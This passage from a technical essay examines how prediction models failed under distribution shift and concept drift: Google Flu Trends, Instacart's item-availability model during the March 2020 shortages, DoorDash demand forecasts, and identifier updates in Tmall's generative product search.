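Cook and colleagues acknowledged that the original model performed poorly in the first wave but concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues concluded that the original model had completely missed the first wave. They could disagree this sharply about the same estimates because correlation does not depend on scale. If flu-like illness accounts for 2%, 4% and 8% of visits in three successive weeks and a model estimates 1%, 2% and 4%, the correlation is 1, even though every estimate is half the true value.

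Olson and colleagues found an extreme case in which the model's estimates correlated closely with the official data but missed almost all of the excess illness. For the national spring wave, the squared correlation was 0.91, compared with a correlation of 0.29 in the earlier evaluation. Part of the difference probably comes from the two weeks of media attention, which Olson and colleagues kept in, since one peak that appears in both series can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The two studies also start the wave on different dates. Despite the high correlation, the weekly percentages above the normal seasonal level added up to 10.3 in the official data and 0.3 in the model's estimates. In New York City, each extra percentage point of flu-like visits raised the estimate by only 0.05 points. Even the updated model, with a squared correlation of 0.98 in the 2009–10 season, captured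 only about three-quarters of the excess illness that autumn.

Correlation is a reasonable measure of whether estimates rise and fall at the right time, and the original model did put the autumn peak in the right week. Cook and colleagues knew that correlation could not measure magnitude, so they also reported the RMSE. Google's 2013 paper *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, said that the start and peak of the season were the primary measures of accuracy and that the number of cases was generally secondary. It also said that officials used predicted flu levels to decide how to stock and distribute vaccine. The number of cases matters a great deal for those decisions.

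### Two years of overestimates

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agree that the original model missed the 2009 pandemic. The updated model did reasonably well at first, but they report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were above the CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Its mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction, was 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC reports and the time of year had an error of 0.311, so out-of-date official figures were a better guide to current flu than Google's live estimate. The searches still carried useful information, because combining them with the CDC data reduced the error to 0.232.

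The error was largest in the week of 13 January 2013, when Flu Trends estimated 10.56% of visits and the CDC reported 4.52%. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, at 2.86% compared with the official 1.74%, although the gap was only 1.1 points.

The correct flu figures arrived every week, so label delay was not the obstacle. Each week's error predicted the next, and a simple correction would have removed much of it. Google's staff evaluated the model after every season but did not retrain it, because, according to Copeland and colleagues (2013), the 2009 version had performed well in the following years. However, Stefansen (2014) wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, a post on Google's research blog, that the company retrained the original model once a year. The 2013 paper, which Stefansen co-wrote, mentions only one update since the launch,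 which fits the record of errors better.

### News coverage or changes to Google's search page?

Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season led worried but healthy people to search for flu. The system had a filter for sudden spikes in a query, but the engineers had designed it for surges of three to seven days, the usual length of a news story's effect, and this surge lasted all season. Google had direct evidence that coverage can increase searches for a query. When the *New York Times* printed an example from the model's secret list of queries in 2008, searches for it increased immediately.

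Lazer and colleagues found this explanation tenuous because it doesn't account for the large proportional errors of 2011–12, before the heavy coverage. They also noted that Google's chart of news volume and errors, which supposedly starts in 2004, seems to show news data only from 2010. It therefore leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was intense and the 2009 model's estimates were fairly good. Those estimates are weaker evidence against the explanation than they seem, because Google trained the 2009 model on data that included both episodes, and the selection process would have favoured queries that those scares had not distorted.

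"The Parable of Google Flu" argues that Google changed what people searched for by changing its product. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches on its results pages, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looks up flu and then clicks a suggested search for treatments adds two searches to the count instead of one, though the number of sick people is the same. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

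This evidence is circumstantial. Worried newspaper readers might also have looked up treatments. Google never published the list of queries, and outsiders could not compare people who saw the suggestions with people who didn't. The timing fits, but Google reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012, so almost any date would have fallen near one. Many such small changes could affect a fixed model much as a gradual shift does, even if each happened overnight.

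Google's retraining experiment helps somewhat to choose between the explanations. Copeland and colleagues retrained the model on data from 2003 to 2012 and compared it with the live version over five weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season. The average overestimate fell from about 4.6 points to 2.4. If the added data ended before that winter, roughly half the error came from earlier changes, which a panic that began that winter can't explain. If the data ran into the autumn, the model may also have learned part of the new surge. Either way, past data could not correct the large error that remained, and news coverage is the more convincing explanation for it. Product changes are a plausible cause of the earlier, persistent bias, but nobody has tested them directly.

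### What a planner would have got wrong

The harm to a planner who relied on these estimates would have depended on the decision. The table compares peak shares of visits that were for flu-like illness, using figures from Olson and colleagues and from *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, by Santillana, Zhang and colleagues.

| Outbreak | Official peak | Estimated peak |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% |
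| Spring 2009, New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Autumn 2009, United States, original model | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Autumn 2009, United States, updated model | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Winter 2012–13, United States | 6.1% | 10.6% |

In spring 2009, the Google Flu Trends estimate for New York State stayed close to its normal seasonal level throughout New York City's largest flu epidemic of the decade, so a planner relying on it would have seen almost no sign of the epidemic. The city's figures come from emergency departments and the estimate covers the whole state, so the two levels aren't strictly comparable.

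Suppose a hospital opens an overflow clinic when flu-like illness reaches 5% of visits. Using the original model's estimates, it would have wrongly kept the clinic closed through the autumn of 2009. In 2012–13 it would have correctly opened the clinic, even though the error at the peak was larger (4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 in 2009). If it had ordered supplies in proportion to the expected peak, the order would have been about 44% too small in 2009 and 74% too large in 2012–13. With a threshold of 2.5%, it would have opened the clinic needlessly in the first week of 2012 because of an error of only 1.1 points.

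Flu Trends also got the timing of epidemics wrong, despite the high correlations. By the measure Olson and colleagues used, it put the start of the national epidemic eight weeks early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, and the 2012–13 peak three weeks late. A hospital that relied on these estimates to plan would have hired staff two months too early and kept preparing for the 2012–13 peak after it had passed.

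Someone relying only on Flu Trends would have made these errors. Officials also had the CDC's reports, and the published evaluations do not document any decision that went wrong because of Flu Trends.

### Models that recalibrate every week

In autumn 2013 Google introduced a version that dampened surges linked to news coverage and weighted the queries separately. Lazer and colleagues found that it still overestimated flu in 23 of the next 31 weeks and put the peak about 30% too high. For the 2014–15 season Google switched to a model that used CDC data as the season progressed. In August 2015 it stopped publishing estimates and began sending the search data to research groups and the CDC (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

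Santillana and colleagues had already shown that regular updating could correct a model's errors. They gave each of 100 queries its own weight and recalculated all the weights weekly from the latest CDC report. Their model also overshot in 2012–13, with a peak of 7.7% compared with the official 6.1%. The weekly update corrected this two weeks later, as soon as the official figures showed the error, by giving less weight to queries about flu's incubation period, for example, and more to "flu symptoms".

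*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes ARGO, a model that adds earlier CDC figures to individual search queries to predict this week's flu level. Each week it learns new weights from only the previous two years of data. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, leaving about 14 of the 100 queries. The table gives each method's RMSE in percentage points, converted from the ratios in the paper. The simplest method repeats the CDC's figure from the previous week.

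| Flu season | Repeat last week's figure | Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2011–12 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 2012–13 | 0.50 | 2.22 | 0.34 |
| 2013–14 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 2014–15 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

ARGO combines past flu levels, which react slowly to a sudden outbreak, with searches, which react too strongly to public alarm. In the week that H1N1 appeared, past levels made ARGO's estimate too low, but a week later the model had shifted weight from them to searches. At the 2012–13 peak it shifted weight from searches to past levels and was one week late, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues reconstructed these estimates afterwards, though they limited the model to CDC reports from earlier weeks. They warn that abrupt changes to the search engine, or to how it displays health information, would still reduce ARGO's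 accuracy until it adjusted.

Flu Trends fared better in later research. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after releasing them, so officials at the time were also working with imperfect numbers. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) compared the Google estimates and the CDC's first releases with the final figures. Excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the first releases, but its estimates were available about a week earlier. A standard statistical correction using the previous three weeks of data reduced Flu Trends' error by 44%. In 2012–13, the same correction reduced it from 5.75 to 0.62, so Google could have avoided the worst failure with data it already had.

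*Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) found that adding search data to a good flu model brought the largest gains in short-term forecasts. The gains were only marginal for the timing and height of the seasonal peak, which planners need to know months ahead.

Google researchers returned to the problem in *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024). They use a language model to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combine these lists into a summary of all searches, instead of selecting particular queries. In principle this should work better when wording changes, because a new phrase for an old symptom gets similar numbers. The method would not by itself distinguish searches by people who are sick from searches by people who are only worried about illness.

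### AI answers in search

Google has since changed its results page far more than it did in 2011. It now puts AI-written answers above the links for many health questions, and some people skip the search engine altogether. In a 2024 poll cited in *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions*, 17% of US adults said they used AI chatbots at least monthly for health information. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* is a 2025 interview study of how people use these tools. Neither paper measures how the volume or wording of flu searches has changed.

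A good answer at the top of the results page may lower search counts by saving people a second search, while suggested follow-up questions could raise them, as the 2011 suggestions may have done. People who get used to chatbots may also type full sentences. The original Flu Trends would have missed most of those because it counted only exact matches, treating "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" as different queries. A model like ARGO can reweight queries whose meaning has changed, but it can't recover searches that people now make elsewhere.

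## Stock on the shelf: Instacart's availability model in March 2020

Instacart is a North American grocery delivery service that keeps no stock of its own. A customer orders from a local store through the app, and a paid "shopper" collects the items there and delivers them. The app can't reserve items before the shopper picks them up, and stores send stock data only about once a day, according to Instacart's description of its technology. The company therefore has to predict what will be on the shelf. Shoppers report whether they found each item as they fill an order, so Instacart finds out whether its predictions were right much faster than Google did with flu, but in March 2020 they still went badly wrong.

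The model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each listing (one product in one store). Its inputs include the store's location, the item's past availability, the time of day and the day of the week. It learns from whether shoppers scan an item into the cart or mark it "not found", according to Instacart's 2023 posts on the system. The design is older than the pandemic. *Predictive Inventory Availability* (Prasad, Rao and Stanley, 2019), an Instacart patent application, describes a model that predicts the same probability for the items in a delivery order.

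When the score is low, the app can label the item as low in stock, leave it out of search results, or ask the customer to choose a replacement in advance.

### A fall from 93% to 61%

Vanian (2020), in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. Customers who normally bought toilet paper occasionally were clearing the shelves of it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Instacart's 2020 interview with its chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, gives a similar figure, a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found, but dates the drop to the beginning of March. Orders reached six times the previous year's level, and the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month.

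Customers ordered a different mix of products, which is input shift. At the same time, a given product became less likely to be in stock at a given store and hour, which is concept drift.

The metric could be the share of ordered items that shoppers found (the found rate) or the share of predictions that were correct. Vanian calls it "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found" but also writes of its accuracy. Schaaf's similar figure suggests the found rate. The difference matters because the found rate falls when shelves empty, even if every prediction is right. If customers order ten items, each correctly scored at 0.6, shoppers will find about six of them.

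Separating empty shelves from wrong predictions would require the average score of the items that customers ordered, which neither 2020 account gives. Both also omit how many orders the metric covered and how long the low point lasted. According to the later posts, the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, so the model was wrong, but the posts don't give the size of the error. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Instacart. Even Vanian relied on an interview with Sharath Rao, the company's machine-learning director, and on a company graph.

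By 9 June the metric had recovered to about 85%. If it was the found rate, shoppers were still failing to find 15% of items, about twice the 7% before the pandemic.

### From a wrong score to a lost customer

When the model overestimates an item's availability, the item looks like any other in the app. The customer orders it, and the error appears only when a shopper finds the shelf empty. The shopper then has to look for a replacement or leave the item out, and the customer may cancel if too much is missing.

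Small changes in the found rate have a large effect on the share of orders that are complete. If each item's availability were independent of the others, about 48% of ten-item orders would be complete at a found rate of 93%, and fewer than 1% at 61%. Items in a store tend to run out together, so the real share was probably higher, but it must still have fallen steeply.

Instacart wrote in 2023 that the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock spiked at the start of the pandemic, though its chart of these spikes has no published scale. The company was also short of shoppers and took on hundreds of thousands of new ones. Time that shoppers spent looking for out-of-stock items was therefore time they needed for other customers' orders.

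Customers whose orders had a perfect found rate were twice as likely to order again as those whose orders had a low one. The effect was larger for new customers, and Instacart had many of them that spring. Instacart ran experiments on this question but did not publish detailed results or define a "low" rate. The doubling may partly reflect differences between customers, since someone who orders a few common items is more likely to receive all of them.

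### Why the best threshold moved

Instacart could avoid most of these failures by showing only items that are almost certain to be in stock. But it would then hide many items that are on the shelf, and customers who see too small a selection may also lose confidence in the service. The company calls this the trade-off between selection and found rate.

A hypothetical store with 1,000 listings shows how a shortage changes the trade-off. Suppose the penalty is 3 for showing an item that turns out to be missing and 1 for hiding an item that was available. By the threshold formula, the app should show any item with at least a 0.75 chance of being found. The model was calibrated before the shortage, and its scores have not yet changed in response.

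| Score | Listings | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 85% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 60% | 30% |

Assume that customers want each listing equally often. With a threshold of 0.75, the app shows 800 listings, and shoppers find 91% of what customers order. After the shortage, the app shows the same 800 listings, but shoppers find only about 73% of what customers order. The middle group now has a true probability of 0.6, so the app should hide it. Raising the threshold on the score to 0.9 hides that group and leaves 500 listings, and shoppers then find 80% of what customers order.

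If customers want each listing once, the expected loss is 330 before the shortage and 720 after it. Raising the threshold lowers the loss to 540. The change needs no new model, whereas retraining has to wait until shoppers have reported enough missing items. The higher threshold also hides 180 items that are on the shelf, which is worthwhile only because a missing item adds three times as much to the loss as a hidden one.

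A single threshold for the whole store is crude. Suppose half of the middle group is paper goods, which shoppers now find 30% of the time, and half is tinned food, which they still find 90% of the time. Hiding the whole group gives a loss of 180, but hiding only the paper goods gives a loss of 90. Instacart therefore built thresholds that its staff can set separately by retailer, location and product category.

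In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott gives the example of three models under test, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight user groups, which would need 576 thresholds if each combination had its own. Instacart gives each model a base threshold and adds or subtracts a fixed amount, a "delta", for each segment that applies. With this method, the example would need only 20 numbers, made up of three base thresholds and 17 deltas. During a shortage of baby formula, the team changed only the delta for that category.

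Adding deltas together assumes their effects are separate, which may not be true if one retailer runs out of formula in only one region. Prescott reports that as the segments multiplied, adjusting each independently did not always give the best overall result. Instacart then automated the process with a feedback loop that monitors the selection shown, the found rate and customers' behaviour, and recommends new deltas. The simplest adjustment uses the average difference between score and found rate. After the shortage, the 800 visible listings in the invented store have an average score of 0.91 but a found rate of 0.73. Raising the threshold by that difference, to about 0.94, would correctly hide the middle group.

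Neither of the 2020 accounts mentions a threshold change in March. In its 2023 posts, Instacart describes the method as a response to crises in general and gives no figures for the method's separate effect.

### What a threshold cannot repair

Moving a threshold changes how many items the app shows but not how the model ranks them. Suppose one brand of toilet paper has a score of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.2, while another has a score of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.9. Any threshold that shows the second brand also shows the first, even if it is set separately for toilet paper in that store. The model has to produce better scores to fix this.

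A high threshold can also reduce new data. Customers can't order what the app hides, so shoppers rarely report on it, and an item's score may stay low after it is restocked. Prescott describes a related problem with updating stored scores. Instacart refreshes some of them when an item appears in search results, but hidden items don't appear there, so it also refreshes all scores several times a day, partly to give those items a chance to return.

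### Faster scoring, newer data and a new model

Instacart's first fixes in 2020 were to run the model more often and change how much history it used. It began scoring listings every hour, instead of every three hours (according to Vanian) or every two (according to Schaaf). Scoring more often lets the model use new shopper reports sooner, but doesn't change what it infers from them. Instacart later wrote that reports took several hours to reach the model, which must have limited the benefit.

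The company also retrained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and adjusted the settings that control how it learns. According to Schaaf, the company cut the model's look-back period from 30 days to one week or even three days. A simple average shows why this helped, though the real model is more complicated. Suppose shoppers normally find an item 95% of the time, and this suddenly drops to 40%. With equal numbers of reports each day, a seven-day average falls below 75% on the third day, while a 30-day average doesn't do so until the 11th.

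A short window has too few reports for items that people rarely buy. If an item is available 90% of the time and only three shoppers have looked for it, there is a 27% chance that at least one failed to find it. A single failure would bring the average below 0.75 and hide the item. With 30 reports, the chance of an average that low is under 1%. Rao told Vanian that Instacart had to trade off the volume of data against its freshness.

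Some of the fixes did not depend on better predictions. Instacart gave retailers a tool for reporting their per-customer purchase limits, so that the app would not accept orders the store would refuse. The app also began to hide items that were probably out of stock, such as baking yeast in early April. Later, Instacart added a middle option between showing an item normally and hiding it, a "Request" button that warns the customer that stock is low. The button and stock labels together reduced the number of baskets containing items that were unlikely to be available, and orders increased.

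The new model that Instacart described in 2023 avoids having to choose one window for every item. It has three components:

- The general component estimates how often shoppers usually find the item, using the most local and recent sample that is large enough. For bananas, this may be one store over the past week. For a rare product, it may be the whole country over 180 days.
- The trending component estimates how far availability over the past half day to 30 days has departed from that usual level.
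- The real-time component uses the latest report from a shopper or retailer, together with how long the item normally takes to return to the shelf.

Instacart calculates the first two for every item each day. Only items with a report from the past ten hours, about 1% of the total, get hourly trending scores and the real-time component. This limit cut computing costs by about 80%. A single report loses value quickly, so frequent scoring would add little for the other 99%.

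The new system can also give different scores for different times, whereas the old model gave only one. Someone who orders at night for the next morning needs to know what the store will have after restocking, while a shopper who is about to leave needs to know what is there now.

According to Prescott, Instacart eventually brought the share of orders with every item found back to its pre-pandemic level. The supporting chart shows only the trend, and the company changed its models, thresholds and labels over the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. Smaller shocks continued during this period, including floods in New York and shortages of tampons and baby formula.

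Missing observations are still a problem. Danker's *Introducing Store View and Second Store Check* describes a 2025 programme that pays shoppers to film shelves. The videos also provide data on products nobody has ordered. In July 2026 Instacart bought Arpalus, whose software identifies products in such videos. Instacart (2026) still described undetected shortages as one of the most persistent causes of dissatisfaction in online grocery shopping. It called its found rate "industry-leading" but did not publish the figure.

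### DoorDash's demand forecasts

The delivery company DoorDash, which agreed in October 2026 to buy Instacart for about $17 billion (Moran, 2026, *DoorDash to buy Instacart for $17B*), had to predict demand instead of stock. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020), which Cai wrote during an internship there, describes a model that forecast orders for each region and half-hour. DoorDash used the forecasts to decide how many drivers it needed and when to offer them extra pay.

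The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May. When restrictions closed dining rooms in 2020, the model severely underpredicted demand. If a forecast is too low, there are too few drivers and meals arrive late. If it is too high, drivers wait without orders. As in the stock-ordering example, even a modest error can change the decision, which here is how many drivers to use.

The old model partly recovered without retraining, probably because its inputs included demand on recent days. DoorDash then built a new version and found that training on a full year of data worked significantly better than training on eight weeks. Using fewer examples from before the pandemic either made little difference or made the results worse.

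The two companies faced different problems, so this does not contradict Instacart's experience. DoorDash's model could get the new level of demand from its inputs, and it needed a long history to learn how demand changes from day to day. DoorDash also worked on its model after demand had become more predictable, whereas Instacart shortened its window while shelves were still emptying.

DoorDash set a target range for the share of forecasts that exceeded actual demand, and judged both versions by how often they fell within it. In a three-week test, the old model was within the range 67% of the time and the new one 95%. The extra data accounted for only part of the improvement, because DoorDash had also aimed the new model at the middle of the range instead of the top, and replaced raw dates and times with the day of the week and the number of hours from the nearest mealtime.

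## Product identifiers: catalogue updates in Tmall's search engine

Instacart's and DoorDash's models fell behind because customers changed what they bought. A search model at Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping platform in China, can also fail because engineers update its product identifiers. The model finds products by generating their identifiers, which partly reflect how well each product sells. Sales change gradually, but when engineers update the identifiers to match current sales, many of them change at once and the model keeps generating the old ones.

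### How a language model finds a product

Most search engines compare a query with stored information about each item. In generative retrieval, a language model writes the identifier of a suitable item piece by piece, and a lookup table turns the identifier into the item. Tmall's identifiers have three parts, as Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Rewrite the SID Map*. The first two are numbers that place the product in a cluster of similar ones. The third depends on the product's rank within that cluster, by this score:

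(0.1 × clicks + 0.3 × additions to the cart + 1.0 × purchases) / (times shown + 10)

The 100 highest-scoring products in a cluster each get their own third number, and the rest share numbers in groups.

Suppose an electric kettle ranks third in its cluster and has the identifier 52-880-3. The model has learned from past shopping data that certain searches lead to 52, then 880, then 3. If a new kettle then enters the cluster in first place and the engineers renumber, the old kettle becomes 52-880-4 and the products below it also move down, so one new product can change most of the identifiers in a cluster. The model still outputs 52-880-3 for those searches, but the table now returns a different kettle.

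This failure is silent because the identifier is valid and the product exists. It is also concept drift, since the correct identifier for the same search has changed while the shopper still wants the same kettle. The shift is sudden for the model, although the market may have changed gradually.

Keeping the old identifiers also causes problems. The third number is a rough signal of which products sell, and it goes out of date. New products also arrive every day, and the supply of numbers is limited, so some products have to share them. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes the same conflict in recommendation systems, where a single identifier has to preserve an item's identity and also adapt to drift.

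### A month of sales changes in one update

Zhu and colleagues used 67 days of Tmall's search logs. They trained a model on the first 30 days and tested it 30 days later, with and without new identifiers based on the latest sales. The model and the set of products stayed the same, so the differences in results came from the identifiers. The hit rate in the table is the share of test searches in which the model's candidates included the product the shopper chose.

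| Candidates | Old identifiers kept | Table and inputs updated | Only table updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0584 | 0.0340 | 0.0226 |
| 10 | 0.2344 | 0.1394 | 0.1056 |
| 100 | 0.5005 | 0.3535 | 0.3172 |
| 1,000 | 0.7035 | 0.6449 | 0.6373 |

Updating both the table and the inputs cut the hit rate by 42% with one candidate and by 8% with 1,000.

For existing products, a month of ordinary market change lowered the hit rate far less than the correction meant to address it. On the day after training, the hit rate was 0.0589 with one candidate and 0.7183 with 1,000. A month later, these rates were about 1% and 2% lower, respectively. The two tests used different searches, so differences this small may be due to chance.

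The old model performed poorly on products added after it was trained, with a hit rate of 0.0180 for one candidate and 0.5127 for 1,000. Renumbering the existing products barely changed these rates, which became 0.0187 and 0.5133.

### Why a long list of candidates hides the damage

The model builds its candidates by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial identifiers at each step and drops the others. With one candidate, the model has to get each number right the first time. With 1,000 candidates, it can keep many third numbers from the same cluster, and the kettle's new number is probably one of them. The kettle still counts as a hit, but it may rank much lower.

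Mean reciprocal rank shows this fall because it averages 1 divided by the position of the right product. A product that drops from position 2 to position 20 still counts as a hit, but its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Over the full 1,000 candidates, mean reciprocal rank fell by 39%, from 0.1164 to 0.0706.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VARG*, kept a Tmall search model fixed and reordered the products within each cluster by recent sales data, which changed the third number in 69.54% of product identifiers. With 100 candidates, the hit rate for the right cluster fell only from 71.80% to 71.56%, while the hit rate for the complete identifier fell by 14.45 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the correct cluster, the model's accuracy on the third number dropped from 36.75% to 21.24%.

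The fall of 14.45 points is close to the 14.7 points that Zhu and colleagues found with 100 candidates. However, both studies used Tmall's data, and five of the six people who wrote *VARG* also worked on the other paper, so this is a repeat measurement rather than independent confirmation.

The effect on shoppers depends on how many candidates the search engine passes on. A second model usually reorders them before display, and it can move the right kettle from position 400 to the top only if that kettle is among them. An engineer who tests with 1,000 candidates would expect to lose 8% of hits, but the loss is 41% if the live system passes on only ten.

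### How the loss grows with the share reassigned

Zhu and colleagues also tried partial updates, giving a product a new identifier only if its rank had moved by more than a set number of places. These tests included new products, so the figures for unchanged identifiers differ slightly from those above.

| Products that got new identifiers | Share of existing products | Hit rate, 1 candidate | Hit rate, 1,000 candidates |
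|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0579 | 0.7043 |
| Moved more than 500 places | 1.65% | 0.0557 | 0.6769 |
| Moved more than 100 places | 7.36% | 0.0553 | 0.6712 |
| Moved more than 10 places | 29.08% | 0.0507 | 0.6568 |
| All whose number changed | 72.75% | 0.0332 | 0.6455 |

The hit rate fell with every increase in the share of products with new identifiers, but not in proportion. With 1,000 candidates, reassigning the first 1.65% of products caused nearly half of the total loss, and almost 3% of searches lost the right product. Products that move more than 500 places may end up too far from their old number for even a long list to include them, or they may be products that many people were searching for that month. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the share itself, because it always reassigned the products that had moved furthest. Reassigning a random 1.65%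 of products would have helped to separate them.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that there is no useful compromise between full renumbering and none. This is correct for the hit rate, which was highest without any reassignment. But the identifiers include sales rank to favour products that sell, and these offline tests did not measure the purchase value of the candidates, so they leave out the main benefit an operator would hope to get from newer ranks.

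### Updating the table without the inputs

The worst results came from updating only the table. The model's input includes the identifiers of products the shopper has clicked on. Suppose a shopper clicked on the kettle yesterday, when its identifier was 52-880-3, and searches for it again today, when it is 52-880-40. If the engineers have updated the click history, the model can reuse the new identifier, and the new table maps it to the right kettle. If they haven't, the model is likely to output the old identifier, which the new table maps to something else.

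Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra loss to this mismatch between inputs and table. With one candidate, it lowered the hit rate from 0.0340 to 0.0226. Updating both the inputs and the table removes the mismatch, but the model has still learned to connect searches with the old numbers.

Such mismatches can easily arise because companies often update the model and the table at different times. Chu and colleagues avoid them by releasing the model, the list of valid identifiers and the table as one version.

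### What retraining repaired

Next, Zhu and colleagues continued training the model on the 30 days of new data, with either the old or the new identifiers for existing products. The table gives hit rates with one candidate.

| Products | Existing identifiers | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Kept | 0.0579 | 0.0637 |
| Existing | Reassigned | 0.0332 | 0.0466 |
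| New | Kept | 0.0180 | 0.0376 |
| New | Reassigned | 0.0187 | 0.0330 |

For existing products, retraining recovered just over half of the performance lost when identifiers were reassigned. The retrained model was still worse than the old model with its old identifiers. With 1,000 candidates, retraining recovered about 80% of the loss, so a long list again makes the problem look smaller. When existing identifiers stayed the same, retraining improved results for existing products and more than doubled the hit rate for new ones.

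A more thorough retraining might have closed the gap. The main phase of the original training ran for 10,000 steps, while the retraining ran for 5,000 at a quarter of the learning rate and repeated only the last of three training stages. The skipped first stage teaches the model to produce each product's identifier from its description, and reassigning identifiers makes that knowledge obsolete. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method was simple and that a better one might recover part of the loss.

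They also acknowledge that basing identifiers on sales rank makes updates unusually frequent and large. They expect the same harm from any reassignment, such as one that follows retraining of the model that forms the clusters, but they tested only changes to the third number. All the data come from one platform, and the comparison of keeping and reassigning identifiers covers one month. For the final seven days of the logs, the published results cover only the policy of keeping identifiers.

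### Tmall's live test and its monthly rebuild

In a three-week live test on 20% of traffic in Tmall's app, the total value of purchases rose by 1.16%. Both the new system and the comparison system kept existing identifiers and added new products, but the new system retrained its model every seven days, while the comparison system used a model that was two months old. The test therefore measured the benefit of regular retraining. The paper reports no comparison of kept and reassigned identifiers on live shoppers and gives no margin of error for the increase.

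Zhu and colleagues advise operators never to change identifiers that a model has already learned. The system that Chu and colleagues describe keeps them fixed for only a month at a time. Suppose the third number in the identifiers of products A, B and C is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and a new product D ranks between A and B. D then shares the number 1 with B, and the existing products keep their numbers. When the model generates the identifier that B and D share, the table returns both products, and a later ranking model chooses between them.

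The engineers rebuild all the identifiers once a month. This clears away the shared numbers that accumulate as products arrive, and it updates the sales ranks. Before releasing anything, they convert the training data and click histories to the new numbers and retrain the model. The paper does not compare this schedule with rebuilding less often.

### When old identifiers do more harm than new ones

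Other research supports changing identifiers, provided the new ones stay compatible with the model. In *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval*, Baikalov, Bagautdinov and Muravyov (2026) studied identifiers that group items by who clicks on them or buys them. These groups go out of date as people's habits change. They rebuilt the groups from recent data, then relabelled the new numbers to match the old ones as closely as possible. For example, if most items that used to have 17 in first position now have 203, the 203 is changed back to 17. Most numbers therefore keep roughly their old meaning.

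They tested this on beauty products, music and short videos by checking what share of the items people later chose were among 500 candidates. After further training on recent data, the share for beauty products was 16.5% with the old identifiers, 15.7% with rebuilt ones and 17.6% with rebuilt and renamed ones. For short videos, renaming raised the share from 35.1% to 41.0%. Training a new model from scratch took eight to nine times as much computing and did better only on beauty products.

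In a longer test on the videos, results with the old identifiers fell sharply over three updates. By the end, even rebuilding the identifiers without renaming worked much better than keeping the old ones.

Baikalov and colleagues' results contradict a general rule against changing identifiers, but not the measurements at Tmall. Their new identifiers contained better information about which items belong together, while Tmall's changed only the order of items by sales within a cluster. They also measured success mainly on lists of 500 candidates, a length at which Tmall's losses would have looked fairly small.

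Another option is to keep sales out of the identifier altogether. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model for the US retailer Target that takes recent clicks and purchases as inputs, counted over periods such as the past 7, 14 and 30 days. A product's sales can then change without changing its identifier. This model only orders candidates that other systems have found, so it could work alongside generative retrieval but not replace it.

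### Software documentation that moved

Search systems that work from each document's text don't have to memorise identifiers, as generative models do. *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora* (2025) compared the two kinds on growing collections. Two text-based methods remained stable on new documents: BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, and dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Generative models adapted poorly with numeric identifiers but did better with identifiers made of words, because new documents often use language similar to that of existing ones.

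*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) shows how well text-based search can cope with a large reorganisation of software documentation. The study used 203 programming questions about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, to search ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's main repository shrank by 67% in that year, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%.

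The 2025 collection still supported 639 of the 640 facts needed to answer the questions, because other repositories had taken over or duplicated much of the material. For example, one file-loading tool had moved to the competing library LlamaIndex. A language model judged which documents were relevant, so the exact counts depend on its accuracy.

Kuissi and colleagues also checked whether 14 search models kept the same order from best to worst. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of the 91 pairs of models that kept their order minus the share that swapped. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means as many pairs swapped as stayed.

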